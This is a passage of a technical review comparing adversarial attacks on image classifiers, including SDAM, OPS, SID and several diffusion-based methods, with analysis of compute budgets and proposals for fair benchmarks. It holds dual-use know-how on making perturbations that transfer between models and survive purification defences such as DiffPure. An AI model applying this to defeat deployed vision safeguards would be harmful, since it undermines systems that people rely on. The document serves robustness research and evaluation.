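PAM was tested in both the benchmark and the SDAM paper, which allows a rough estimate of how SDAM would do in the benchmark. The only ordinary victim model the two sets of tests share is Inception-v3. PAM fooled it 73.3% of the time in the benchmark, which is odds of 2.7 to 1. In the SDAM paper's tests, SDAM multiplied PAM's odds by between 2.3 and 4.0. If those factors also held for the benchmark's different surrogate and image size, SDAM would reach 86% to 92%. That is in the same range as STM (88.3%), L2T (90.7%), BSR (90.8%) and DEM (91.0%), and well below OPS (98.7%). There is no basis for an estimate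 on transformers.

### What a simple attack gains from more copies

DEM is a useful baseline for judging complicated methods because it adds little to DIM. DIM resizes and pads the image once per iteration, while DEM averages the gradients of several copies, each resized by a different factor. In the benchmark, this change raised the average from 49.6% to 68.1%.

Seven of the 15 attacks listed after DEM, including Admix and PAM, score lower than DEM. Another, AITL, trains a neural network to choose transformations for each image but only ties with DEM. Wang and colleagues attribute these results to researchers overlooking relevant baselines. They also criticise testing an input transformation only against attacks that refine the gradient calculation, which are often weaker.

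SDAM averages over 100 gradients and DIM uses only one, so comparing them mixes the effect of the generated pictures with the effect of the extra averaging. PAM is a better baseline in this respect because it uses 32 gradients, though that is still fewer than SDAM uses.

The ablation on the number of generated pictures does not separate these effects, because each additional picture adds five gradient evaluations. The three-picture setting would allow a fair comparison with Admix, since SDAM-Fast with five scale copies then needs 15 gradients per iteration, as many as Admix. However, Liu and colleagues describe only the general trend of the ablation curve.

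Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report how much computation an attack needs. They note that many recent methods get their strong results from averaging over more copies of the image.

### Matching the number of copies

Some recent studies do control for this. Zhou and colleagues ran their attack, SID, with 20 copies per iteration, the same number as BSR, SIA and S²IM. SID cuts the image into four blocks and gives each block a 50% chance of being mixed with a shrunken copy of the whole image. It then shrinks the result by up to 10%, pads it to place it at a random position, and may flip it. Because the mixed-in picture is a copy of the attacked image, it belongs to the same class, and SID needs no image generator.

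The main table still gives DIM only one copy, but a separate test gave it as many copies as SID. That test used SID without block mixing, leaving only the shrinking and repositioning. SID still transferred better to several victims, so the number of copies does not account for its whole lead over DIM.

SID's tests are also closer to SDAM's than the benchmark's are, since both studies used Inception-v3 as a surrogate and tested several of the same victim models. The table compares their success rates in percent and includes DIM's results from each study to indicate roughly how difficult each test was.

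| Tested on | DIM, SDAM study | DIM, SID study | SDAM | SID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-v4 | 62.2 | 71.5 | 93.7 | 97.3 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 58.5 | 65.5 | 93.1 | 95.7 |
| Inc-v3ens3 | 22.2 | 31.6 | 72.3 | 77.3 |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 21.6 | 31.0 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| IncRes-v2ens | 11.1 | 17.5 | 46.8 | 52.8 |

SID scored higher than SDAM on all five victim models, using a fifth as many gradients and no generated images. But the SID study was an easier test, because DIM's odds of success were 1.3 to 1.7 times as high there as in the SDAM study. SID's odds were 2.4 and 1.6 times SDAM's on the two ordinary models and 1.1 to 1.3 times as high on the three adversarially trained ones. Allowing for the easier test, SID seems to be ahead on ordinary models and level or slightly behind on adversarially trained ones.

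Liu, Ye and colleagues varied the number of copies for six attacks. Their own attack, FRO, cuts the image into three strips along each side, stretches some and shrinks others while keeping the overall size, and then tilts the whole picture in perspective by up to 15 degrees. The table shows success rates for four of the attacks when they are crafted on ResNet-18 and tested on CaiT, a vision transformer. It omits SID because the paper gives two conflicting sets of results for it.

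| Attack | 10 copies | 21 copies | 101 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIA | 54.0 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| DeCoWA (warps the image elastically) | 56.3 | 64.1 | 72.7 |
| OPS | 55.0 | 67.4 | 82.6 |
| FRO | 73.5 | 78.9 | 85.0 |

All four attacks improve with more copies, but OPS gains 27.6 points and SIA only 12.2. With ten copies, OPS is slightly behind DeCoWA and 18.5 points behind FRO. With 101 copies, it is almost ten points ahead of DeCoWA and only 2.4 behind FRO. Comparing attacks at only one number of copies can therefore favour one of them, even when all use the same number.

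OPS probably gains so much because its transformations vary more, so additional copies keep adding something new. SDAM might behave the same way, or it might level off early if its generated images resemble one another.

Simple attacks do best when computation is very limited. Guo and colleagues plotted success on ViT against running time and found that DIM and DEM beat OPS settings that ran about as fast. They explain that most of OPS's operations are less effective than DIM's resizing, and an attack that draws only a few operations may miss resizing. Extra computation helps less when an attack already uses a lot of it. Raising the number of gradients per iteration from 101 to 901 increased OPS's success on ViT only from 71.2% to 76.3%.

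### Equal gradients can take unequal time

Attacks that compute the same number of gradients can still differ greatly in speed. Liu, Ye and colleagues used an RTX 3090 to time attacks with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and 101 copies per iteration. FRO took 1.85 seconds per attacked image, SIA 2.11, OPS 9.50, DeCoWA 24.0 and SID 39.5. SID took 21 times as long as FRO to compute the same number of gradients (1,010).

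Some of this time goes into the transformations, but much of the difference comes from how the attacks are coded. The available versions of OPS, DeCoWA and SID process their copies largely one after another, while FRO and SIA process them together, which is faster but needs more memory. Comparing attacks by running time alone would therefore penalise some of them for unoptimised code.

Counting gradient evaluations leaves out some of the computation. It misses the extra forward passes that L2T runs through the surrogate after each update to adjust its probabilities. It also misses all the computation inside an image generator, which matters most for SDAM. By the earlier estimates for the same graphics card, SDAM takes 261 to 351 seconds per attacked image and SDAM-Fast takes 27 to 45. OPS took 9.5 seconds with almost the same number of gradients.

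At the speed that Liu, Ye and colleagues measured, OPS at its largest setting of 9,010 gradients would take about 85 seconds, a quarter to a third of SDAM's estimated time. The SDAM estimates assume Inception-v3, a slower network than ResNet-18, so the real gap would be somewhat smaller. Even so, an attacker deciding whether to generate 200 pictures should compare SDAM with OPS at several thousand gradients rather than with PAM at 320.

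### A fair test of SDAM

The first comparison should give every attack about 100 gradients per iteration. Most attacks can reach that number by changing a setting:

| Attack | Inputs per iteration |
| --- | --- |
| SDAM and SDAM-Fast | 20 generated pictures × 5 scale copies |
| Admix | 20 photographs × 5 scale copies |
| STM | 20 repainted pictures × 5 scale copies |
| PAM | 25 flat colours × 4 copies |
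| DIM, BSR, SID and FRO | 100 altered copies |
| OPS | 10 noise patterns × 10 transformations, plus the attacked image |

Some attacks gain more than others from additional copies, so the test should also cover smaller and larger budgets, such as 10, 20 and 400 gradients. SDAM can reach these with 2, 4 and 80 pictures. Each attack would then have a curve instead of a single score, and an attack whose default setting doesn't suit 100 copies could still do well at another budget. PAM, for example, might gain little from 25 colours, since its designers kept only the eight that transferred best.

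The second comparison would give every attack the same running time, including the time to generate pictures, on the same graphics card, and would process all copies in batches. It should also list generation time separately, so that readers can work out what a faster generator would change. SDAM-Fast should have two entries, one for generating its pictures during the attack and one for loading them from storage.

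Using ResNet-50 as a surrogate would make the results comparable with the benchmark, and using Inception-v3 would make them comparable with SDAM's original tests. A vision transformer should be the third surrogate, since both earlier sets of results used convolutional surrogates. The victims should include the benchmark's four transformers, and the averages should exclude the surrogate itself.

Attack success rates differ especially widely against the DiffPure defence, where PAM succeeds 19.9% of the time, STM 43.6% and OPS 88.9%. They differ much less against the benchmark's adversarially trained model, where all 19 attacks succeed between 40.3% and 60.9% of the time. The results on this model and on RS would be easier to interpret if they counted only images that the victim classified correctly before the attack.

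SDAM's settings also need to be chosen using images and victim models outside the test, and the other attacks should get the same amount of tuning. Since SDAM, OPS and most of the others use randomness, each should run several times. For every pair of attacks, the published results should include the number of images on which only one succeeded.

If SDAM did better than other attacks with the same number of gradient computations but worse in the same running time, its generated images would be useful but too slow to make, and a few-step generator might make the attack competitive. If it also did worse with the same number of gradient computations, faster generation could not make it competitive, because it would still be behind even if generating the images took no time.

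## What changes when the attack runs through the diffusion model itself?

SDAM probably treats its generated images as constants, so no gradient passes through Stable Diffusion. Other attacks differentiate through the diffusion model. Some put a denoiser between the attacked image and the surrogate and keep the perturbation budget. Others adjust a latent inside Stable Diffusion until the decoded image fools the surrogate, which means dropping the budget.

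### Denoising the image before the surrogate sees it

Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, introduced DiffPGD. It builds on projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes the same steps as I-FGSM and clips the result to the budget. At each iteration, DiffPGD adds a little noise to the attacked image, removes it with a diffusion model, and computes the loss on the cleaned picture:

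$$\hat x_t=\mathrm{Den}(x_t),\qquad x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{\epsilon}\Big(x_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_t}J(\hat x_t,y)\big)\Big).$$

Den is image-to-image generation without a prompt. The main tests use three steps of a 50-step schedule, which is a strength of 0.06 compared with SDAM's 0.7, so the cleaned picture is almost a copy of the input.

DiffPGD gives the surrogate only the denoised version of the attacked image, which corresponds to a mixing ratio of 0 in SDAM. At that ratio, pictures that didn't depend on the attacked image would provide no gradient. DiffPGD's entire gradient comes through the denoiser, so it optimizes for a perturbation that survives denoising.

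The attack produces an attacked image, which stays within the usual perturbation budget of 16, and a denoised version of it, which looks more natural but may exceed that budget.

Making adversarial images that survive denoising helps most against purification. Xue and colleagues made adversarial images on ResNet-50 and tested them on five classifiers, each behind a purifier. On ResNet-50 itself, PGD images succeeded 35% of the time and DiffPGD images within the perturbation budget succeeded 88% of the time. On the other four classifiers, the success rates were 17% to 26% for PGD and 28% to 38% for DiffPGD. PGD is a weak baseline because it uses neither momentum nor input transformations.

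### Why differentiating through many steps is expensive

Suppose the denoiser takes *K* steps, from a noised image $s_K$ to a clean one $s_0$. If $D_k$ is the derivative of the output of step *k* with respect to its input, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{x_t}J=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_K}\;D_K^{\top}D_{K-1}^{\top}\cdots D_1^{\top}\,\nabla_{s_0}J.$$

A program evaluates this from right to left, starting at the surrogate's loss and working back one denoising step at a time. Each $D_k$ depends on the values inside the denoising network during step *k*. Those values normally have to stay in memory until the backward pass reaches that step, so memory use grows roughly in proportion to *K*. Every step also needs a backward pass, which adds to the running time. When an attack only generates images, the program can discard these values as it goes.

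Xue and colleagues kept *K* small for this reason, and also proposed an accelerated version. It replaces the whole product of derivatives with a constant *c*:

$$\nabla_{x_t}J\approx c\,\nabla_{\hat x_t}J.$$

The attack still runs the denoiser forward, but it computes the gradient at the cleaned picture and applies it directly to the attacked image. Any positive value of *c* gives the same update, because the update uses only the gradient's sign. According to Xue and colleagues, this halves the time and uses 75% less graphics memory, while the success rate remains high.

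The same shortcut would leave SDAM unchanged. If the derivative of each generated picture were *c* times the identity, the gradient for every blend would become

$$\frac{\eta+(1-\eta)c}{2^i}\,\nabla_uJ(u_{ij},y).$$

The factor $\eta+(1-\eta)c$ is the same for every picture and scale copy, so it cancels as η did before. SDAM would have to use the generator's true derivative to gain anything from running the attack through the diffusion model. The approximation should also be much worse at a strength of 0.7, where a generated picture differs greatly from its input.

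### A classifier trained on noisy images

Lei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner*, questioned whether DiffPGD needs a diffusion model. They suspected that its benefit comes from learning how images look under noise, not from denoising. To test this, they used a classifier that was trained on noisy ImageNet pictures and also takes the noise level as an input. Such classifiers exist to steer a diffusion model toward a chosen class.

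The ScorePGD attack adds fresh noise to the attacked image at each iteration and changes the image to lower the probability that this classifier gives the true label. It needs one gradient evaluation per iteration and no denoising. A variant, U-ScorePGD, adds the loss of an ordinary surrogate, computed on the image without noise.

The table shows average success rates in percent on four unseen residual networks at a budget of 16. PGD, DiffPGD and U-ScorePGD use ResNet-50 as the ordinary surrogate. The times are for one 256 by 256 image.

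| Attack | No purification | Purification | Seconds for 10 iterations | Seconds for 50 iterations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 76.0 | 15.5 | not given | not given |
| DiffPGD | 79.0 | 34.2 | 5 | 23 |
| ScorePGD | 67.9 | 66.0 | 0.4 | 2 |
| U-ScorePGD | 86.2 | 39.3 | 0.6 | 2.7 |

ScorePGD is about 12 times as fast as DiffPGD at this size and about 16 times as fast at 512 by 512. Lei and colleagues also report that it needs less graphics memory.

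Denoising inside the loop gained only three points over PGD on victims without purification, and about one point at a budget of 8. An attacker who expects no purifier would therefore gain little from DiffPGD, at least when the surrogate and victims are all residual networks.

Without purification, ScorePGD did worse than PGD on three of the four victims, but purification hardly reduced its success. U-ScorePGD did best without purification, but purification cut its success by more than half. The ordinary surrogate's gradient seems to steer the attack towards changes that a purifier can remove.

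U-ScorePGD's lead over PGD is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it looks, because U-ScorePGD attacks two networks and PGD attacks one. A fairer baseline would run PGD on ResNet-50 and a second ordinary classifier together.

### Attacking an image denoised in one step

A single denoising step keeps the chain as short as possible. *Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025) studied one-step denoising as a defence for DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, and then put the same denoiser inside the attack. At each iteration, with a chosen probability, the attack adds noise to the image and removes it in one network pass. It then runs the vision model and takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation.

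The attack succeeded when it denoised at every iteration, so the gradient must pass through the denoiser in some form. As with DiffPGD, treating the denoised picture as a constant would leave no gradient. The paper mentions no approximation like the one in accelerated DiffPGD, so the attack presumably uses the denoiser's exact derivative.

The table shows the model's classification accuracy (%) when the defence also denoises the image at a low noise level. Lower accuracy is better for the attacker. Without an attack, accuracy was 95.5%.

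| Attack | No denoising in the attack | Denoising in half of the iterations | Denoising in every iteration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 46.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MI-FGSM | 9.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| SIA | 2.2 | 3.7 | 6.2 |

Denoising greatly strengthened PGD and helped MI-FGSM less. It slightly weakened SIA, which randomly alters its input and had already broken the defence without a diffusion model. Ordinary input transformations can therefore provide some of the benefit that DiffPGD gets from a denoiser.

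More noise did not make the attack stronger in general, and perturbations found through heavy noise seem to work mainly against defences that also use heavy noise. When PGD denoised every input from a high noise level, accuracy on the resulting images was 93.3% without a defence and 93.1% with low-noise denoising. Denoising from the same high noise level as a defence lowered accuracy to 80.6% even on clean images. The attack reduced it further to 64.5%, compared with 79.4% for ordinary PGD.

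These white-box tests use 50 iterations and a budget of 3. They measure whether a perturbation survives denoising, but not whether it transfers to another classifier.

### Changing the latent instead of the pixels

DiffAttack makes Stable Diffusion's output the adversarial example. In Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, the attack works as follows:

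1. Stable Diffusion compresses the clean image into a latent.
2. The attack runs a deterministic denoising schedule backward for five of its 20 steps. This gives a noisier latent from which the usual denoising would nearly recover the original.
3. It denoises this latent with a prompt that names the true class, decodes the result, and gives the picture to the surrogate.
4. It passes the gradient back through the decoder and all five denoising steps, and adjusts the noisier latent.
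5. After 30 rounds of adjustment, the decoded picture is the adversarial example.

Besides the surrogate's loss, the attack minimises two terms that come from attention maps, which record how strongly parts of the model's input relate to one another. The first spreads the link between the class name and the picture evenly over all pixels, so that Stable Diffusion no longer locates the object. The second preserves the picture's structure by keeping the relations among its regions close to those in the original. The attack sets no limit on how much an individual pixel may change.

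Chen and colleagues measured the time and memory needed to attack one 224 by 224 image on an RTX 3090, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. MI-FGSM took 0.2 seconds and used 302 MB. DiffAttack took about 150 times as long (29.9 seconds) and used about 47 times as much memory (14,083 MB).

That time is similar to the earlier estimate for SDAM-Fast on the same card and about a tenth of the estimate for SDAM. DiffAttack runs 30 × 5 = 150 denoising steps during its adjustments, while SDAM runs about 7,000. Each DiffAttack step is slower because it needs a backward pass, and takes roughly 0.2 seconds including all other work. At that pace, differentiating through all of SDAM's steps would take about 23 minutes per attacked image.

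DiffAttack's transfer depends heavily on the surrogate. With ResNet-50, it averaged 60.8% on ten unseen classifiers, compared with 50.2% for MI-FGSM. With Inception-v3, the surrogate in most of SDAM's tests, it averaged 34.6% and MI-FGSM 39.4%. (Chen and colleagues report accuracy, and these are the corresponding error rates.)

In an ablation without the diffusion model, which changed the pixels directly with a budget of 16, the average from Inception-v3 was 25.5%. Adding the diffusion model raised it to 33.5%, and then adding the term that spreads attention raised it by another 1.1 points. On four adversarially trained models, the diffusion model raised the average from 32.0% to 53.1%. Adding the diffusion model also removed the pixel budget, so some of these gains may come from allowing larger changes.

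Chen and colleagues also suggested using a diffusion model as an input transformation. An attack would add noise to the image, denoise it with some randomness, and average over the slightly different results. SDAM does much the same, with heavier noise and blending.

### Retraining the generator for each image

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *TRAIL* that adjusting only the latent is too restrictive, because Stable Diffusion learned to produce natural pictures and an adversarial example also needs features that mislead classifiers. TRAIL therefore updates the weights of the denoising network 100 times for each attacked image. The objective combines the surrogate's loss with the mean squared difference between the generated picture and the original.

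Differentiating through the full denoising process would again take too much memory. TRAIL picks a random step, denoises up to that point without tracking gradients, and then predicts the clean latent directly. The gradient passes only through this last prediction, the decoder and the surrogate, so the backpropagation path does not grow with the number of denoising steps. This gradient omits the effect of the new weights on the earlier steps.

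After retraining, TRAIL adds noise for eight steps of an 80-step schedule, then removes it with the altered network. It also steers each denoising step with the gradient of the same objective.

TRAIL transferred better than DiffAttack from all four surrogates tested. These are average success rates on seven unseen classifiers, in percent:

| Surrogate | DiffAttack | TRAIL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MobileNet-v2 | 62.3 | 75.3 |
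| ResNet-50 | 67.3 | 75.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | 61.7 | 65.8 |
| Swin-B | 55.5 | 63.9 |

ACA, an earlier attack on the latent, came within half a point of TRAIL at 63.4% with Swin-B. The paper compares TRAIL only with attacks that have no pixel budget, so the results do not show whether it beats a good input transformation.

The TRAIL paper says the attack takes no more time than other diffusion-based attacks but gives no running times or memory figures. TRAIL must compute a gradient for every weight it retrains, which DiffAttack avoids by changing only the latent.

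### Recomputing steps to save memory

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, report that memory in earlier attacks of this kind grows roughly linearly with the number of denoising steps. IDATA avoids storing the steps by making each one reversible. It keeps two copies of the latent, *z* and *w*, and updates them in turn:

$$z'=a\,z+b\,\varepsilon(w),\qquad w'=a\,w+b\,\varepsilon(z').$$

Here ε is the denoising network and *a* and *b* are fixed numbers for that step. Given the new pair, the program can recover the old one exactly:

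$$w=\frac{w'-b\,\varepsilon(z')}{a},\qquad z=\frac{z'-b\,\varepsilon(w)}{a}.$$

This works because the network's input in each formula is already known when the program needs it. A second reversible operation mixes the two copies to keep them close together. During the backward pass, the program recovers one step, computes its gradient, and discards that step before moving to the previous one. The memory used to store values for the denoising steps therefore doesn't grow with the number of steps. However, each step needs two network evaluations, and the program has to repeat work during the backward pass.

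With 20 of 50 denoising steps, reversibility lowered peak memory from 37.9 GB to 13.1 GB, which fits easily within the 24 GB on an RTX 3090. The average success rate barely changed, from 67.1% to 67.3%. Pan and colleagues do not report running times.

IDATA also restricts its perturbation to the low-frequency part of the latent, which holds coarse shapes more than fine texture, and adds a penalty based on LPIPS, a score for how different two images look. The low-frequency restriction made the changes less visible, lowering LPIPS from 0.159 to 0.138, but it also reduced the transfer success rate slightly, from 67.3% to 65.0%.

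On ten unseen classifiers, IDATA had a modest lead over DiffAttack of 1.8 points with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 3.8 with Swin-B and 3.5 with Mixer-B. Pan and colleagues' averages for Inception-v3 include the surrogate itself. Excluding the surrogate, IDATA scores 37.6% and DiffAttack 34.6%, both below the 39.4% that Chen and colleagues measured for MI-FGSM on the same images and classifiers.

### Why success rates alone cannot rank these attacks

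MI-FGSM has a higher success rate, but its images contain more visible noise, so it is not the better attack for every purpose. In comparisons with SDAM, the looser pixel limit favors DiffAttack, TRAIL and IDATA. They may change some pixels by much more than SDAM's maximum of 16 levels, as long as the picture still looks natural.

An attack's success rate is meaningful only if the original label still describes the altered image. A pixel budget of 16 largely ensures this. Without any limit, an attack could turn a photograph of a cat into one of a dog, and the test would count the classifier's correct answer, "dog", as a success for the attack because the stored label is "cat". Attacks without a pixel budget therefore need another way to check that the label still applies, ideally by asking people.

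Chen and colleagues showed that the success rate depends strongly on how much change is permitted. They used VGG-19 as the surrogate and compared DiffAttack with S²I, the frequency-based transformation, both alone and combined with other methods. A lower FID means the images look more natural as a group.

| Attack | Average success on ten unseen classifiers | FID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untouched images | 10.6 | 57.8 |
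| S²I | 51.0 | 82.9 |
| S²I with momentum | 68.6 | 100.0 |
| S²I with momentum and DIM | 73.8 | 104.5 |
| DiffAttack | 61.8 | 63.9 |
| DiffAttack without structure controls | 74.5 | 96.2 |

Dropping the controls that preserve the picture's structure raised DiffAttack's success by 12.7 points and moved it from well behind the best S²I combination to slightly ahead. TRAIL has a similar trade-off, since adding more noise before the final denoising raised its success but made the pictures less like the originals.

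FID cannot replace the pixel budget, because it does not compare each picture with its original. An attack could swap every photograph for a natural picture of something else and still get a good FID. LPIPS does compare each picture with its original, and the two measures can disagree. With Swin-B as the surrogate, DiffAttack had a better FID than S²I (65.5 vs. 68.2) but a worse LPIPS (0.138 vs. 0.114).

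A fair comparison would hold the visible change constant. Pan and colleagues allowed an LPIPS of at most 0.14 when choosing how many denoising steps to use. One could lower SDAM's budget until its images met the same limit, then run all the attacks on the same surrogates and victims. Alternatively, one could clip DiffAttack's output to SDAM's limit of 16 levels per pixel.

DiffPGD and ScorePGD already follow those rules, so an attacker could compare them directly with SDAM, but their published tests use different surrogate and victim models. The table shows how the attacks differ, with budgets in brightness levels per pixel.

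| Attack | Where the generator sits | Do gradients pass through it? | Constraint on the image | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SDAM and SDAM-Fast | beside the attacked image, as a source of pictures | probably not | budget of 16 | generating 200 or 20 pictures |
| DiffPGD | between the attacked image and the surrogate | yes, through every step | budget of 16 for the image before denoising | memory and time for the backward passes |
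| Accelerated DiffPGD | between the attacked image and the surrogate | no, a constant replaces its derivative | budget of 16 for the image before denoising | running the denoiser forward |
| ScorePGD and U-ScorePGD | nowhere, a noise-trained classifier replaces it | not applicable | budget of 8 or 16 | one or two gradient evaluations per iteration |
| Attack on one-step denoised images | between the attacked image and the victim | yes, through one step | budget of 3 | one forward and backward pass through the denoiser per denoised input |
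| DiffAttack | at the end, producing the adversarial example | yes, through five steps | no pixel budget, penalty on structural change | 14 GB of memory |
| TRAIL | at the end, with weights retrained for each image | yes, through one prediction | no pixel budget, penalty on mean squared difference | 100 weight updates per image |
| IDATA | at the end, producing the adversarial example | yes, through 20 reversible steps | no pixel budget, penalty on LPIPS | 13 GB of memory and repeated network passes |
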